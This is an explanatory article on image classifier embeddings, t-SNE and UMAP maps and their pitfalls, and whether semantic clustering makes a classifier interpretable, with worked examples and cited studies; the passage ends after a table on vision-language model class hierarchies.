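# Does semantic clustering in image embeddings make a classifier interpretable?

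## What is an image embedding, and what would count as explaining a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label, such as "cat" or "lorry", from a fixed list. Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, which pass the picture through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers that govern this arithmetic, called weights, come from training on pictures that people have labelled. By the last layer, the network has turned the picture into a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the picture's embedding, and it computes the label from that list alone.

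Pictures of related things often have similar embeddings, a tendency called semantic clustering. Photographs of dogs lie close to other photographs of dogs, and often closer to photographs of cats than to photographs of lorries. Many papers on classifiers plot the embeddings and treat well-separated groups as a sign that the network has learned something meaningful. One might also explain the classifier by saying that it labels a picture "cat" because the picture's embedding lies among those of other cat pictures. Whether that is an explanation depends on how the classifier computes the label from the embedding, and on what an explanation is required to do.

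### From picture to label

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, write a classifier as two functions, one applied after the other. The feature extractor, f, comprises every layer but the last. It takes the image x, which is a list of pixel values, and returns the embedding h = f(x). The last layer, the head, then computes one score per class:

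scores = Wh + b

Here W is a table of weights with one row for each class, called the class vector, and b holds one number for each class, called the bias. To compute the score for "cat", the head takes the dot product of the embedding and the cat vector, which means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the products. It then adds the cat bias. The network predicts the class with the highest score.

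The raw scores, which engineers call logits, can be any size and can be negative. A function named softmax turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total:

p(cat) = exp(score of cat) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

Softmax keeps the classes in the same order, so it affects how confident the answer looks and leaves the answer alone.

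Calvin University's *Image Embeddings*, a teaching notebook, divides a real classifier into a feature extractor and a head. It starts with EfficientNet, a network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, gives it a new head for five kinds of flower, and trains the whole network for one pass over 2,936 pictures. The resulting classifier labels 86% of 734 held-out photographs correctly. The feature extractor turns each photograph's 196,608 numbers (256 by 256 pixels in three colours) into an embedding of 1,280. The head has five class vectors of 1,280 entries each and five biases, 6,405 numbers in all. *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* (2026) applies the same division to malicious software in image form, using ResNet-18, whose embeddings have 512 entries.

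### Four pictures in two dimensions

An embedding with 1,280 entries is too long to check by hand, so this example uses a hypothetical classifier whose embeddings have only two. It has four classes, all its biases are zero, and its input is one picture of each class. The table shows the head's calculations for the cat picture and compares that picture's embedding with those of the other three pictures.

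| Class | Embedding of its picture | Class vector | Cat picture's score for this class | Cat picture's probability for this class | Distance from cat picture | Cosine with cat picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (10, 1) | (0.5, 2) | 7 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 |
| dog | (10, −1) | (0.5, −2) | 3 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.98 |
| car | (−10, 1) | (−0.5, 2) | −3 | 0.00004 | 20 | −0.98 |
| lorry | (−10, −1) | (−0.5, −2) | −7 | under 0.000001 | 20.1 | −1 |

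The cat score is 10 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 7, and the dog score is 10 × 0.5 − 1 × 2 = 3. To get the cat's probability, softmax divides exp(7), about 1,097, by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. The dog adds exp(3), about 20, to that sum and the two vehicles add almost nothing, so the probability is about 1,097 / 1,117, or 0.98.

Distance here is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between entries. The cat's embedding is 2 from the dog's and 20 from the car's. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). By either measure, the dog is the cat's nearest neighbour, the picture whose embedding is closest to the cat's.

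When plotted, the four pictures form two tight pairs, with animals on the right and vehicles on the left, so the semantic clustering is easy to see. But when the head chooses between cat and dog, only the difference between their class vectors matters, and that difference is (0, 4). The first entry of the embedding, which separates animals from vehicles by 20 units, therefore has no effect on the choice. The head separates cat from dog along a different direction, the second entry, where the two pictures differ by only 2.

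Real embeddings are less tidy. For the flower classifier, Calvin University reports a cosine of 0.228 between the embeddings of two sunflower photographs, and cosines of 0.063 and −0.095 between each of those and the embedding of a tulip photograph. The sunflowers are closer to each other than to the tulip, as one would hope, but their embeddings still point in very different directions. With only three photographs, this is just an illustration.

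Two further measures deal with whole groups. A class centroid is the average of the embeddings of a class's training images; with a single picture per class, as above, each picture is its own centroid. The silhouette score, which the statistician Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1987, measures how well a given grouping fits the distances. For each point, take the average distance to the other members of its own group ("own") and the average distance to the members of the nearest other group ("other"). Then

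silhouette = (other − own) / the larger of the two

and the score for the whole set is the average over all points. Values near 1 mean tight and well-separated groups, values near 0 mean points on a border, and negative values mean that points lie closer to another group than to their own.

With animals in one group and vehicles in the other, the cat's average distance is 2 to the rest of its own group and about 20.05 to the other group, which gives a silhouette score of 0.90. Grouping the cat with the car and the dog with the lorry lowers the score to −0.45, although the embeddings have not changed. A silhouette score therefore measures how well the embeddings fit a grouping that somebody has supplied, usually the class labels, and a high score does not rule out other groupings in the network.

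A common rule of thumb counts an average score above 0.7 as strong, above 0.5 as reasonable and above 0.25 as weak, though high scores are harder to reach when embeddings have many entries. Working classifiers can score quite low. *Neighborhood Feature Pooling for Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2025) reports 0.45 for its own method on a set of ground-terrain images, and 0.30 and 0.32 for two competing methods. It computes these scores on the full embeddings rather than on a flattened plot of them.

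### Two things called feature visualisation

The phrase "feature visualisation" covers two quite different kinds of picture, and confusing them makes the evidence look better than it is.

To make an embedding map, a researcher runs many images through the feature extractor, reduces the embeddings to two dimensions with a method such as t-SNE, which tries to keep near neighbours close together, and plots each image as a dot coloured by class. *HyperPointFormer* (2025), which describes a network for labelling 3D scans with the help of spectral data, has a "Features visualization" section that consists of such a map. It presents the distinct clusters as a demonstration of "the network's ability to learn meaningful and discriminative representations". *Physics-Aware Complex-Valued State Space Model with Scattering-Prior Feature Modulation* (2026) does the same for radar images of land, under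 the same heading. Groups that follow the class labels can fairly be called "discriminative", but "meaningful" is a larger claim, and the map doesn't show what in the images produced the groups.

The other is the synthesised feature image, a new picture made to activate one unit inside the network (or raise one class score) as much as possible. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes the procedure. It starts from random noise, calculates whether a small change to each pixel would raise or lower the unit's activation, adjusts all the pixels accordingly, and repeats. Without constraints, this produces high-frequency static that strongly activates the unit but resembles nothing, so practitioners penalise fine-grained noise, shift or rotate the picture slightly between steps, or keep it close to a learned model of natural photographs. Stronger constraints give more lifelike pictures, but some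 of what appears may then come from the constraint and not from the network.

Optimisation is worth the trouble because it separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. One unit in *Feature Visualization* looked at first like a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. When the procedure had to produce several different images for the unit, some had no eyes, and fur texture became the better description. A search through real photographs then turned up a spoon with a dog-like colour and texture that also activated the unit.

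An embedding map, then, shows where images end up, and it treats the feature extractor as given. A synthesised feature image comes from working backwards through the extractor, from a unit to the pixels, and it gives some evidence about what the unit responds to. (The name has had still other uses. The 2017 article remarks that researchers had also applied it to methods that mark which part of a photograph a response depends on.)

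### How a network with published weights can be a black box

Anyone can download EfficientNet, run it and print every number it computes, so it is not a black box in one common sense of the term. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) uses "black-box" for closed models, whose weights the provider withholds, and contrasts them with models whose weights are available.

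In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, a philosophical study of opaque methods in astronomy, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) call a model a black box when people can see its inputs and outputs but not why it produces those outputs. This can happen because access is restricted or because the model is too complex. Complexity affects all users equally, including the people who built the model. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) draws the same distinction between proprietary functions and functions too complicated for any human to comprehend, and puts deep networks in the second group.

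A feature extractor with published weights is still a black box because it is so complex. A patient person could check any single multiplication in it, but that wouldn't explain why one arrangement of pixels yields 10 in the first entry of the embedding and another yields −10. The head is easy to follow because it is a single matrix multiplication with a few thousand weights. The part that is hard to understand is the computation that produces the embedding, whereas semantic clustering is a property of the embedding itself.

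### Transparency and post-hoc interpretation

"Interpretable" is at least as vague as "black box". In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) found that papers freely called models interpretable but seldom defined the term. He sorted their claims into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else we can learn from a trained model and may not explain how it works.

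He distinguishes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could work through the whole calculation from the input and the weights in reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, weight and intermediate calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure, for instance whether one can prove that it settles on a single solution. He lists verbal explanations, visualisations, local explanations of single decisions, and explanation by example as forms of post-hoc interpretation.

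Lipton classes t-SNE plots of embeddings and synthesised feature images as post-hoc visualisations. He classes showing an image's nearest neighbours in the embedding as explanation by example, though he says the division is not absolute. He thinks post-hoc methods can convey useful information, and notes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way, without access to the workings of their brains. But he warns that such interpretations can be both plausible and misleading, so anyone who offers one should specify what it is meant to achieve and then show that it does.

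The classifier's head is a linear model, but that isn't enough to make even this last step interpretable in Lipton's sense of decomposability. Decomposability requires inputs that are individually meaningful, and Lipton expressly rules out linear models built on anonymous features. The head's inputs are 1,280 unnamed numbers. Although its arithmetic is simple, we don't know what those numbers represent until somebody explains the extractor.

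### Three tests for an account of a classifier

The word "interpretable" is vague, so it is more useful to ask what a proposed explanation of a classifier can do, which means checking three things.

The prediction test is whether the account correctly predicts the classifier's outputs on new images. For some purposes, that may be enough. Doboszewski and Elder argue that people can establish that an opaque method is reliable without examining how it works, as they do with scientific instruments, provided that independent methods can check its results. But showing that a method is reliable does not explain it. Rudin also points out that an account that matches a model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user may not know which cases.

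The cause test is whether changing what an account names changes the output in the way the account implies. Rudin gives an example in which an account can predict the outputs but name the wrong cause. Suppose a program forecasts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are both correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a rule that mentions race could match the forecasts fairly well. Yet changing only the race on a prisoner's file would not change the forecast.

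An account passes the mechanism test if it shows how the pixels lead to the output. This test is the closest to what Lipton means by transparency, and it is the hardest to pass.

The account that semantic clustering most naturally suggests is that the classifier picks the class whose centroid is nearest to the picture's embedding. This is true of the four-picture classifier for every embedding, ties aside, because the highest score and the nearest centroid both depend only on whether each of the two entries is positive or negative. Large trained networks come to behave in much the same way. Papyan and colleagues trained three network designs on seven image datasets, continuing long after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training images. As training went on, the share of test images on which the head and the nearest-centroid rule disagreed fell towards zero.

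So the account does well on the prediction test. In the toy classifier it also passes the cause test, as long as the cause is a position in the embedding. Changing the second entry of the cat's embedding from 1 to −1 moves the embedding onto the dog's centroid, and the head then outputs "dog".

It fails the mechanism test. It misdescribes even the head of the toy classifier, which computes dot products with (0.5, 2), not distances to (10, 1). More importantly, it doesn't explain how the picture became an embedding. Suppose one feature extractor responds to the shape of an animal and another responds to the grass the animal usually stands on, a spurious cue that goes with the class in the training pictures but isn't part of what "cat" or "dog" means. Both could give these four pictures exactly the embeddings in the table. The clusters, centroids, silhouette score and explanation would then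 be identical, even though the two networks would classify a cat on a sofa differently.

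## What do maps of classifier features show, and how far can they be trusted?

An embedding map is a two-dimensional version of the embeddings, produced by an algorithm, and flattening them always distorts some distances. Whether the map shows groups that exist in the embedding, and how accurately it shows their separation, depends on what the algorithm preserves.

### From nearest neighbours to maps

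An early demonstration of semantic clustering came with AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Its designers displayed five test photographs, each next to the six training photographs whose activations in the last hidden layer, a list of 4,096 numbers, were nearest to its own. The neighbouring dogs and elephants stood in a variety of poses, and most neighbours were not close to the test photograph when compared pixel by pixel. The distances were measured in the full embedding, not on a flattened map, but a figure like this can show only a few pictures.

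A map can show thousands of images at once. In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues trained a network with AlexNet's design on ImageNet, froze its weights, and used the activations of its later layers as features for other tasks. They numbered the features by layer. DeCAF5 is the output of the last convolutional layer (convolutional layers scan the picture with small filters), DeCAF6 comes from the next layer, and DeCAF7 comes from the last layer before the head. Strictly speaking, DeCAF7 is the network's embedding, but the best-known maps show DeCAF6.

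Donahue and colleagues made their maps with t-SNE, using photographs that were not in the training set. They coloured the dots by broad categories from the upper levels of WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from the specific to the general. They did not use the 1,000 ImageNet classes, partly because a plot of so many classes is very hard to read and partly because features near the output ought to separate the training classes anyway. The network's training labels did not include broad distinctions such as indoor versus outdoor, so a map that separated indoor from outdoor photographs would show something that training had not directly required.

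The broad categories formed clear groups on the map of DeCAF6, but not on the map of the first pooling layer, near the start of the same network. Donahue and colleagues also mapped two kinds of hand-designed feature: GIST, which summarises the overall layout of a scene, and LLC, which describes a picture by its small local patches. Those maps also had clusters, but they did not follow the semantic categories. The team then mapped DeCAF6 for SUN-397, a separate dataset of scenes in 397 categories such as abbey, diner and stadium, and again found indoor and outdoor scenes in different regions.

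The contrast between layers fits other evidence about such networks. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) note that many networks trained on natural images learn much the same first layer, whatever the dataset or task. This layer detects blobs of colour, and edges and stripes at particular angles. Two photographs of kitchens need not have similar edges in similar places, so one wouldn't expect them to be neighbours at this layer.

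Donahue and colleagues devoted only a small part of the paper to maps and most of it to measuring how well simple classifiers performed on the frozen features. For Caltech-101, a collection of pictures of about a hundred kinds of object, they trained a linear classifier on 30 pictures per class and tested it on the rest. With DeCAF6 it scored 86.9%, 2.6 percentage points better than the best earlier method, which combined five hand-designed features. The choice of layer mattered a good deal. A plain logistic regression scored 84% with DeCAF6 but only 63% with DeCAF5. On SUN-397, a linear classifier using DeCAF7 scored 40.9%, compared with 38.0% for the previous best.

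In a control experiment mentioned in a footnote, the team replaced the trained weights with random ones, and the features performed about as well as traditional hand-designed features. The footnote gives no figures, and the paper has no map of the untrained network. Even so, the result suggests that part of the features' usefulness comes from the architecture rather than from training. Finding out what training contributed to a map requires a map of the same network with random weights, so papers that present embedding maps should include one.

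Donahue and colleagues argued that DeCAF6 features were a good starting point for recognising new classes because they grouped pictures by categories outside the training labels. The transfer scores supported this. They wrote of "semantic knowledge implicit in these features" but did not claim that the clusters explained why the network gave a photograph a particular label.

The blog post *Visualizing Representations* recommends maps for "helping us understand what a neural network is doing", and praises Andrej Karpathy's maps of ImageNet photographs as an example. In *t-SNE visualization of CNN codes*, Karpathy arranged 50,000 photographs by their 4,096-number embeddings and displayed the photographs themselves instead of dots. He warned that no two-dimensional layout can reproduce such a space precisely, so in one version he drew a line between each pair of adjacent photographs, bright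 red if their full embeddings were far apart and black if they were close. The red lines show where the map has put unlike pictures side by side. Few published maps mark such errors in a comparable way.

### How t-SNE makes a map

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, turns the distances between data points into probabilities, then searches for an arrangement of dots in the plane that yields similar probabilities (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008, *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*). The method has four steps.

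The algorithm begins by giving each picture a set of neighbour probabilities. For picture i, every other picture j receives a share that depends on d(i,j), the distance between their embeddings:

p(j given i) = exp(−d(i,j)² / 2σ²) / sum of exp(−d(i,k)² / 2σ²) over all other pictures k

The shares add up to 1 and fall off with distance along a bell curve whose width is σ. Suppose there are only two other pictures, at squared distances of 1 and 4, and 2σ² = 1. Then exp(−1) is 0.368 and exp(−4) is 0.018, so the nearer picture gets a share of about 0.95 and the farther one about 0.05.

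Next, the algorithm chooses σ for each picture separately. The user sets a single number, the perplexity, which is roughly how many neighbours each picture should have. Formally, it is 2^H, where H is the entropy of the shares in bits. Two equal shares have a perplexity of 2, while shares of 0.95 and 0.05 have a perplexity of about 1.2, since the second picture hardly counts. Van der Maaten and Hinton suggest values between 5 and 50. The algorithm widens or narrows each bell curve until its shares have the chosen perplexity, so pictures in crowded regions get narrow curves and isolated pictures get wide ones. It then combines the two shares for each pair, p(j given i) and p(i given j), into one number p(i,j), scaled so that the numbers for all pairs add up to 1.

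The third step defines similarity between dots on the map, and here the algorithm replaces the bell curve with a t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly. If D(i,j) is the distance between two dots, then

q(i,j) = [1 / (1 + D(i,j)²)] / sum of the same expression over all pairs

t-SNE uses the t-distribution on the map because a plane has less room than a space with many dimensions. Doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by 1,024 in ten dimensions, while doubling the radius of a circle multiplies its area by only 4. A flat map that reproduced the short distances correctly would therefore have far too little room for the points at moderate distances, which van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. The t-distribution lets the algorithm represent a moderate distance by a much longer one. Ignoring the totals in the denominators, the bell curve in the example above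 has a height of 0.78 at distance 0.5 and 0.018 at distance 2. The t-distribution reaches the same heights at distances of about 0.53 and 7.3, so the longer distance is 4 times the shorter one in the embedding but nearly 14 times on the map. Some of the white space between the islands on a t-SNE map comes from this stretching.

Finally, the algorithm scatters the dots at random near the centre of the map and moves them a little at a time to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

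mismatch = sum over all pairs of p(i,j) × log(p(i,j) / q(i,j))

This measure penalizes the two kinds of error very differently. If a pair has p = 0.1 but the map gives it only q = 0.01, the pair adds 0.23 to the sum. If a pair has p = 0.01 and the map gives it q = 0.1, the pair itself adds nothing, and the error increases the sum only because the q values must add up to 1, which leaves less for other pairs. So the algorithm mainly keeps close neighbours together and does much less to keep distant pictures apart in the right proportions. Van der Maaten and Hinton also multiplied all the p values by 4 for the first 50 of their 1,000 steps. This early exaggeration, as they call it, pulls groups into tight clumps with empty space between them, so whole clumps can move past each other.

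The class labels determine only the colours of the dots, not their positions, so agreement between colour and position is informative.

A map with well-separated classes isn't necessarily evidence that a network has learned anything. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested the method on 6,000 handwritten digits without using a neural network. They first condensed the pixel values to 30 numbers by principal component analysis (PCA), a standard linear method, and the ten digits separated almost perfectly on the map. Photographs are harder than digits, and the DeCAF map of the first pooling layer suggests that their semantic categories do not separate that early in a network. For a classifier of simple, uniform pictures, however, a map of the raw pixels might look nearly as good as a map of the embeddings.

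Groups can also follow something other than the labels. In van der Maaten and Hinton's map of face photographs, some people's ten pictures split into two clusters, usually because the person faced another way, had a different expression or wore glasses in some of them.

### Sizes, gaps and clumps

Several conspicuous features of a t-SNE map mean little or nothing, including the relative sizes of its clusters. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran the algorithm on artificial data with known structure. In one test, one cluster was ten times as spread out as the other, yet the two came out about the same size on the map. This happens because t-SNE chooses a separate Gaussian width, σ, for each point, which expands dense clusters and shrinks sparse ones. A class can therefore look more compact than another on the map even if the classifier doesn't represent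 it more tightly.

Gaps between islands are hardly more reliable. Wattenberg and colleagues made three clusters of 50 points, with one pair of clusters five times as far apart as another pair. At a perplexity of 50 the map had roughly the right proportions, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. So if a classifier's map shows the cat island next to the dog island and far from the lorries, we can't tell from the map alone whether that layout reflects the distances in the embedding.

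A t-SNE map can show clusters that do not exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single 100-dimensional cloud with no groups. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed pronounced clusters, while at 30 the points were spread almost evenly. Since 2 is well below the recommended range, the example is more a warning against tuning the perplexity until clusters appear than an objection to t-SNE at ordinary settings. Wattenberg and colleagues recommend plotting the same data at several perplexities.

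### Strong clusters on the map, weak clusters in the embedding

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that a t-SNE map does not show how strongly the original data are clustered, whatever the perplexity setting.

This happens because adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the neighbour shares unchanged. In the small example above, squared distances of 1 and 4 gave shares of about 0.95 and 0.05. If 100 is added to both, exp(−101) and exp(−104) are minute, but the first is still exp(3), or about 20, times the second, so the shares stay the same. In general, adding a constant C multiplies every term in the formula's numerator and denominator by exp(−C / 2σ²), which cancels. The σ that yields the chosen perplexity is therefore unchanged too. The rest of the algorithm depends only on the shares, so the original and altered data have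 exactly the same possible maps.

But the silhouette score changes a great deal. In a hypothetical set of 100 pictures, 50 of cats and 50 of lorries, the squared distance is 1 between any two pictures of the same class and 4 between any two of different classes. A picture's average distance is therefore 1 to the others in its class and 2 to the other class, so the silhouette score is (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance raises the averages to 10.05 and 10.20 and lowers the score to about 0.015. By the usual rule of thumb, the first dataset has reasonable clusters and the second has practically none, but nobody could tell from a t-SNE map which of the two it came from.

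Bergam and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3 that very different datasets can have the same t-SNE maps. For any dataset divided into groups of at least two points, with a defined silhouette score, and any fraction ε greater than 0 and up to 1, there is another dataset, which they call an impostor, whose silhouette score is ε times the original's and which has the same set of maps at every perplexity. The set includes every arrangement at which the algorithm could stop, even imperfect ones. By a corollary for two groups of equal size, a single map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from datasets with any score between 0 and 1, however close to 0.

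They also built an impostor for real data, measurements of 2,638 cells with 50 numbers for each. The two t-SNE plots were practically indistinguishable, although the clusters in the impostor were much weaker. However, the impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell's neighbours rank from nearest to farthest as they did in the original. The theorem therefore concerns how much closer a point is to its own group than to others, not which points are closer.

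This matters for image embeddings because they have many dimensions, and distances between points in many dimensions tend to be nearly equal. The three flower photographs from Calvin University's notebook give some idea of how small the differences can be. For embeddings scaled to length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine. The reported cosines therefore put the two sunflowers 1.24 apart, and the tulip 1.37 from one of them and 1.48 from the other. The distance between the sunflowers is only 9% and 16% shorter than their distances to the tulip. A t-SNE map of thousands of such photographs could show differences of this size as wide empty gaps.

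When the distances between points are nearly equal, small changes to the data can also alter the map drastically. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 points, all the same distance apart. When they adjusted the distances very slightly, t-SNE produced strikingly different maps depending on the adjustment. They designed the adjustments to have this effect, so the experiment gives little indication of how often it happens by accident. Another of their tests shows that a map can hide clusters as well as exaggerate them. They took 400 points in two clear groups in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at their average. The new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two groups disappeared from the map.

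t-SNE can also hide outliers. It gives each point's neighbours shares that add up to 1, so it places even a very remote point fairly close to something. Bergam and colleagues proved a limit on how isolated any single dot can be on a finished map, regardless of the data. In their test on 5,050 credit card transactions, 50 of which were fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. A picture unlike anything in an image classifier's training set might therefore appear on the map as an ordinary member of some class.

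### What the maps get right

As Bergam and colleagues recount, Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) proved that t-SNE produces a clustered map if the data consist of round and sufficiently well-separated clusters. These proofs are consistent with Theorem 3 because they start from data known to be clustered, whereas the reader of a published map has to infer from the map whether the data are clustered. However, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) collected real datasets with good clusters that t-SNE failed to display at reasonable settings. Those datasets did not meet the conditions of the proofs.

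T-SNE's insensitivity to added constants is also useful. If every embedding contains a lot of independent random noise spread over many dimensions, the noise adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE in effect subtracts it. Bergam and colleagues generated two groups of points in increasingly many dimensions, from 250 to 4,000. The distances became more and more alike, but the map still showed the two groups. One can equally describe this as exaggeration or as recovering a real difference from noise.

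In the example of the cats and lorries, the map correctly shows two groups but misrepresents how distinct they are. Once 100 is added to the squared distances, the silhouette score is only 0.015, yet every cat picture's 49 nearest neighbours are still the other 49 cats. A program that labelled each picture by its nearest neighbour would make no mistakes.

The strongest evidence that a classifier map shows real structure is that dots of the same colour lie together. t-SNE can make islands out of random noise, but those islands would contain a random mixture of classes. If thousands of dots of one colour lie together, and the colours come from labels that t-SNE did not use, chance is not a plausible explanation. The embedding must tend to place pictures with the same label near each other. This evidence doesn't extend to the width of the gaps, the shape of the islands or their arrangement,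 which are what make a map look impressive.

### UMAP, repeated runs and common misreadings

UMAP is a newer method that also builds a map by pulling neighbours together and pushing other points apart, and many papers now use it in place of t-SNE. It has the same problems. Bergam and colleagues applied it to their cell data and to the impostor, and the two maps again looked much the same, although some clusters changed position. UMAP was also very unstable for the 200 points with nearly equal distances. Adding a single point disrupted the map less than with t-SNE, but adding several could change the shapes of the clusters considerably. These results come from experiments rather than proofs, and Bergam and colleagues call them preliminary. They also cite Chari and Pachter (2023), who found that both methods badly distorted neighbourhoods and clusters in single-cell genetic data.

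Both algorithms involve random choices, so their maps can change between runs, but a pattern that appears in every run can still be false. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) tested UMAP on 31 datasets, with up to 1,000 runs on each and default settings throughout. On some datasets the maps varied a lot. For one artificial set of circles, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. Maps of a random three-dimensional cloud were almost identical every time, yet they had dense and sparse patches that reflected only noise in the sample. To reduce such false patterns, the paper proposes adding a little random noise to the data before each run. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced them without greatly harming the maps on average.

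Scientists often misread such maps. In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) counted 21,249 papers outside computer science, mathematics and engineering that cite a dimensionality reduction method, and closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. They found that misinterpretation and inappropriate use were common, especially when researchers interpreted the plots by eye. One well-known mistake is to treat the distance between two clusters on the map as a measure of their similarity.

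Cashman and colleagues also describe a mixed workflow in which researchers first use a map to confirm what they already know about the data, then use the same map to look for new hypotheses. Papers on classifiers can easily follow this pattern. Researchers see that the classes separate, as the accuracy had led them to expect, and then feel entitled to interpret the rest of the map. However, the survey left out computer science, so it doesn't show how common this error is among people who build image classifiers.

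### What survives of DeCAF, and how to check a map

The DeCAF transfer scores do not depend on t-SNE, so its problems do not affect them. The scores come from classifiers that used thousands of numbers per picture and were tested on pictures with known labels. They are good evidence that DeCAF6 contains information about categories outside the training set, in a form that a linear classifier can use. They are not direct evidence of tight clusters, because a classifier can do very well on embeddings whose silhouette score is close to zero, as in the example of the cats and lorries.

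The contrast between layers is also reliable, though slightly less certain. Donahue and colleagues used the same pictures, algorithm and colours for both maps, so the difference very probably comes from the features. The agreement between position and broad category on the DeCAF6 map must reflect the order of neighbours in the full space. The absence of groups on the first pooling layer's map is weaker evidence, because t-SNE can miss clusters and the team did not test that layer's features on any task. That map is probably right, though, given what Yosinski and colleagues report about first layers.

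Donahue and colleagues called DeCAF6's clustering on SUN-397 "very good", but a map could look equally good if indoor scenes were only slightly closer to each other than to outdoor ones. The figures they report don't establish how strongly DeCAF6 separates the two groups, which a silhouette score in the full feature space would have measured.

Most of the checks that a map needs take little extra work, because anyone who has made the map already has the embeddings. One can start by finding, say, the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in the full embedding and counting how many share its category. Comparing that count with the number expected by chance, which is about five for two equally common categories, tests whether the grouping exists. The silhouette score in the full embedding measures how distinct the groups are. It has to be calculated there because a score calculated from the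 dots on the map could be 1 when the true score is near 0. The two checks can give different results. For the altered cats and lorries, all of each picture's nearest neighbours share its category, but the silhouette score is 0.015.

Claims about which classes lie near each other need support from distances between class centroids in the full embedding, or from one of the more elaborate methods researchers have used to measure category hierarchies there. Activation atlases replace the dots with synthesised feature images, but their layout needs the same check. If a paper relies on how a map looks, it should include versions with several perplexities, several random starts and a little added noise.

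These scores also need baselines. Computing the neighbour count and silhouette score for the raw pixels, an early layer and the same network with random weights would show how much of the grouping was there before training. Handwritten digits separate well without any network, and in the DeCAF footnote a network with random weights matched hand-designed features. Only the trained network's improvement over these baselines is evidence of what it learned.

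## Do the groups in the full embedding match human categories?

Researchers can build a tree of classes from the distances in the full embedding and compare it with how people classify the same things. They can also ask people which pictures seem alike and check whether those pictures are close together in the embedding.

### Building a tree of classes

The usual method, agglomerative clustering, starts with the class centroids. It merges the two most similar centroids into a group, then keeps merging the next most similar pair of classes or groups until one group contains everything. The merges form a tree, with single classes at the tips and broader groups towards the root. In the four-picture example, cat and dog have a cosine of 0.98, and so do car and lorry, so each pair merges before the animals join the vehicles.

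Some researchers cluster the class vectors instead, which can give a different tree. In the example, the cat vector (0.5, 2) has a cosine of 0.88 with the car vector (−0.5, 2) and −0.88 with the dog vector (0.5, −2), so clustering the class vectors pairs the cat with the car and the dog with the lorry. Papyan and colleagues found that centroids and class vectors line up after long enough training, so the difference should be smaller in a well-trained network.

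Agglomerative clustering produces a tree from any data, including random numbers, so a tree needs checking just as much as a map does. Because each step merges two clusters, even a class that resembles no other is eventually merged with another cluster.

Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, built such trees for 13 vision-language models. Vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known, have one encoder for images and another for text, and are trained to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. They have no fixed list of classes. They classify a picture by comparing its embedding with an embedding for each candidate class and picking the closest. Schwalbe and colleagues made the class embeddings by averaging the embeddings of training photographs, text descriptions, or both.

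The program can also name the groups in the tree, because images and texts share an embedding space. It averages the embeddings of a group's two branches and picks the closest match from a bank of WordNet terms, using each term only once. An ordinary classifier has no text encoder, so its groups have to be named another way.

One of the resulting trees, built from SigLIP image embeddings, covers CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of six kinds of animal and four kinds of vehicle. It groups bird with deer under the name "avifaunal", an adjective for the bird life of a region. A biologist would group deer with horse. The bird and deer photographs may have similar backgrounds, but the tree doesn't show whether they do, because it records only which centroids are close.

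### Image trees and text trees

Schwalbe and colleagues measured how human-like the trees are using three ontologies, which are formal classifications of concepts: SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago. For each group in a tree, they found the most specific concept in the ontology that covers all its members. They scored every link between a group and one of its branches. A link gets 1 if the branch's concept is one or two levels below the group's, 2 divided by the number of levels if it is further down, and 0 if the ontology has no path between them. The average over all links is the tree's hierarchical consistency.

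The table gives averages over the 13 models. CIFAR-100 is a larger relative of CIFAR-10, and CUB contains only birds.

| Dataset | Classes | Accuracy, image centroids | Accuracy, text centroids | Consistency with Yago, image | Consistency with Yago, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 87.9% | 83% | 0.708 | 0.710 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 66% | 56% | 0.713 | 0.757 |
| CUB | 200 | 75.4% | 4.4% | 0.871 | 0.824 |
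| ImageNet | 1,000 | 68.5% | 62.7% | 0.775 | 0.795 |

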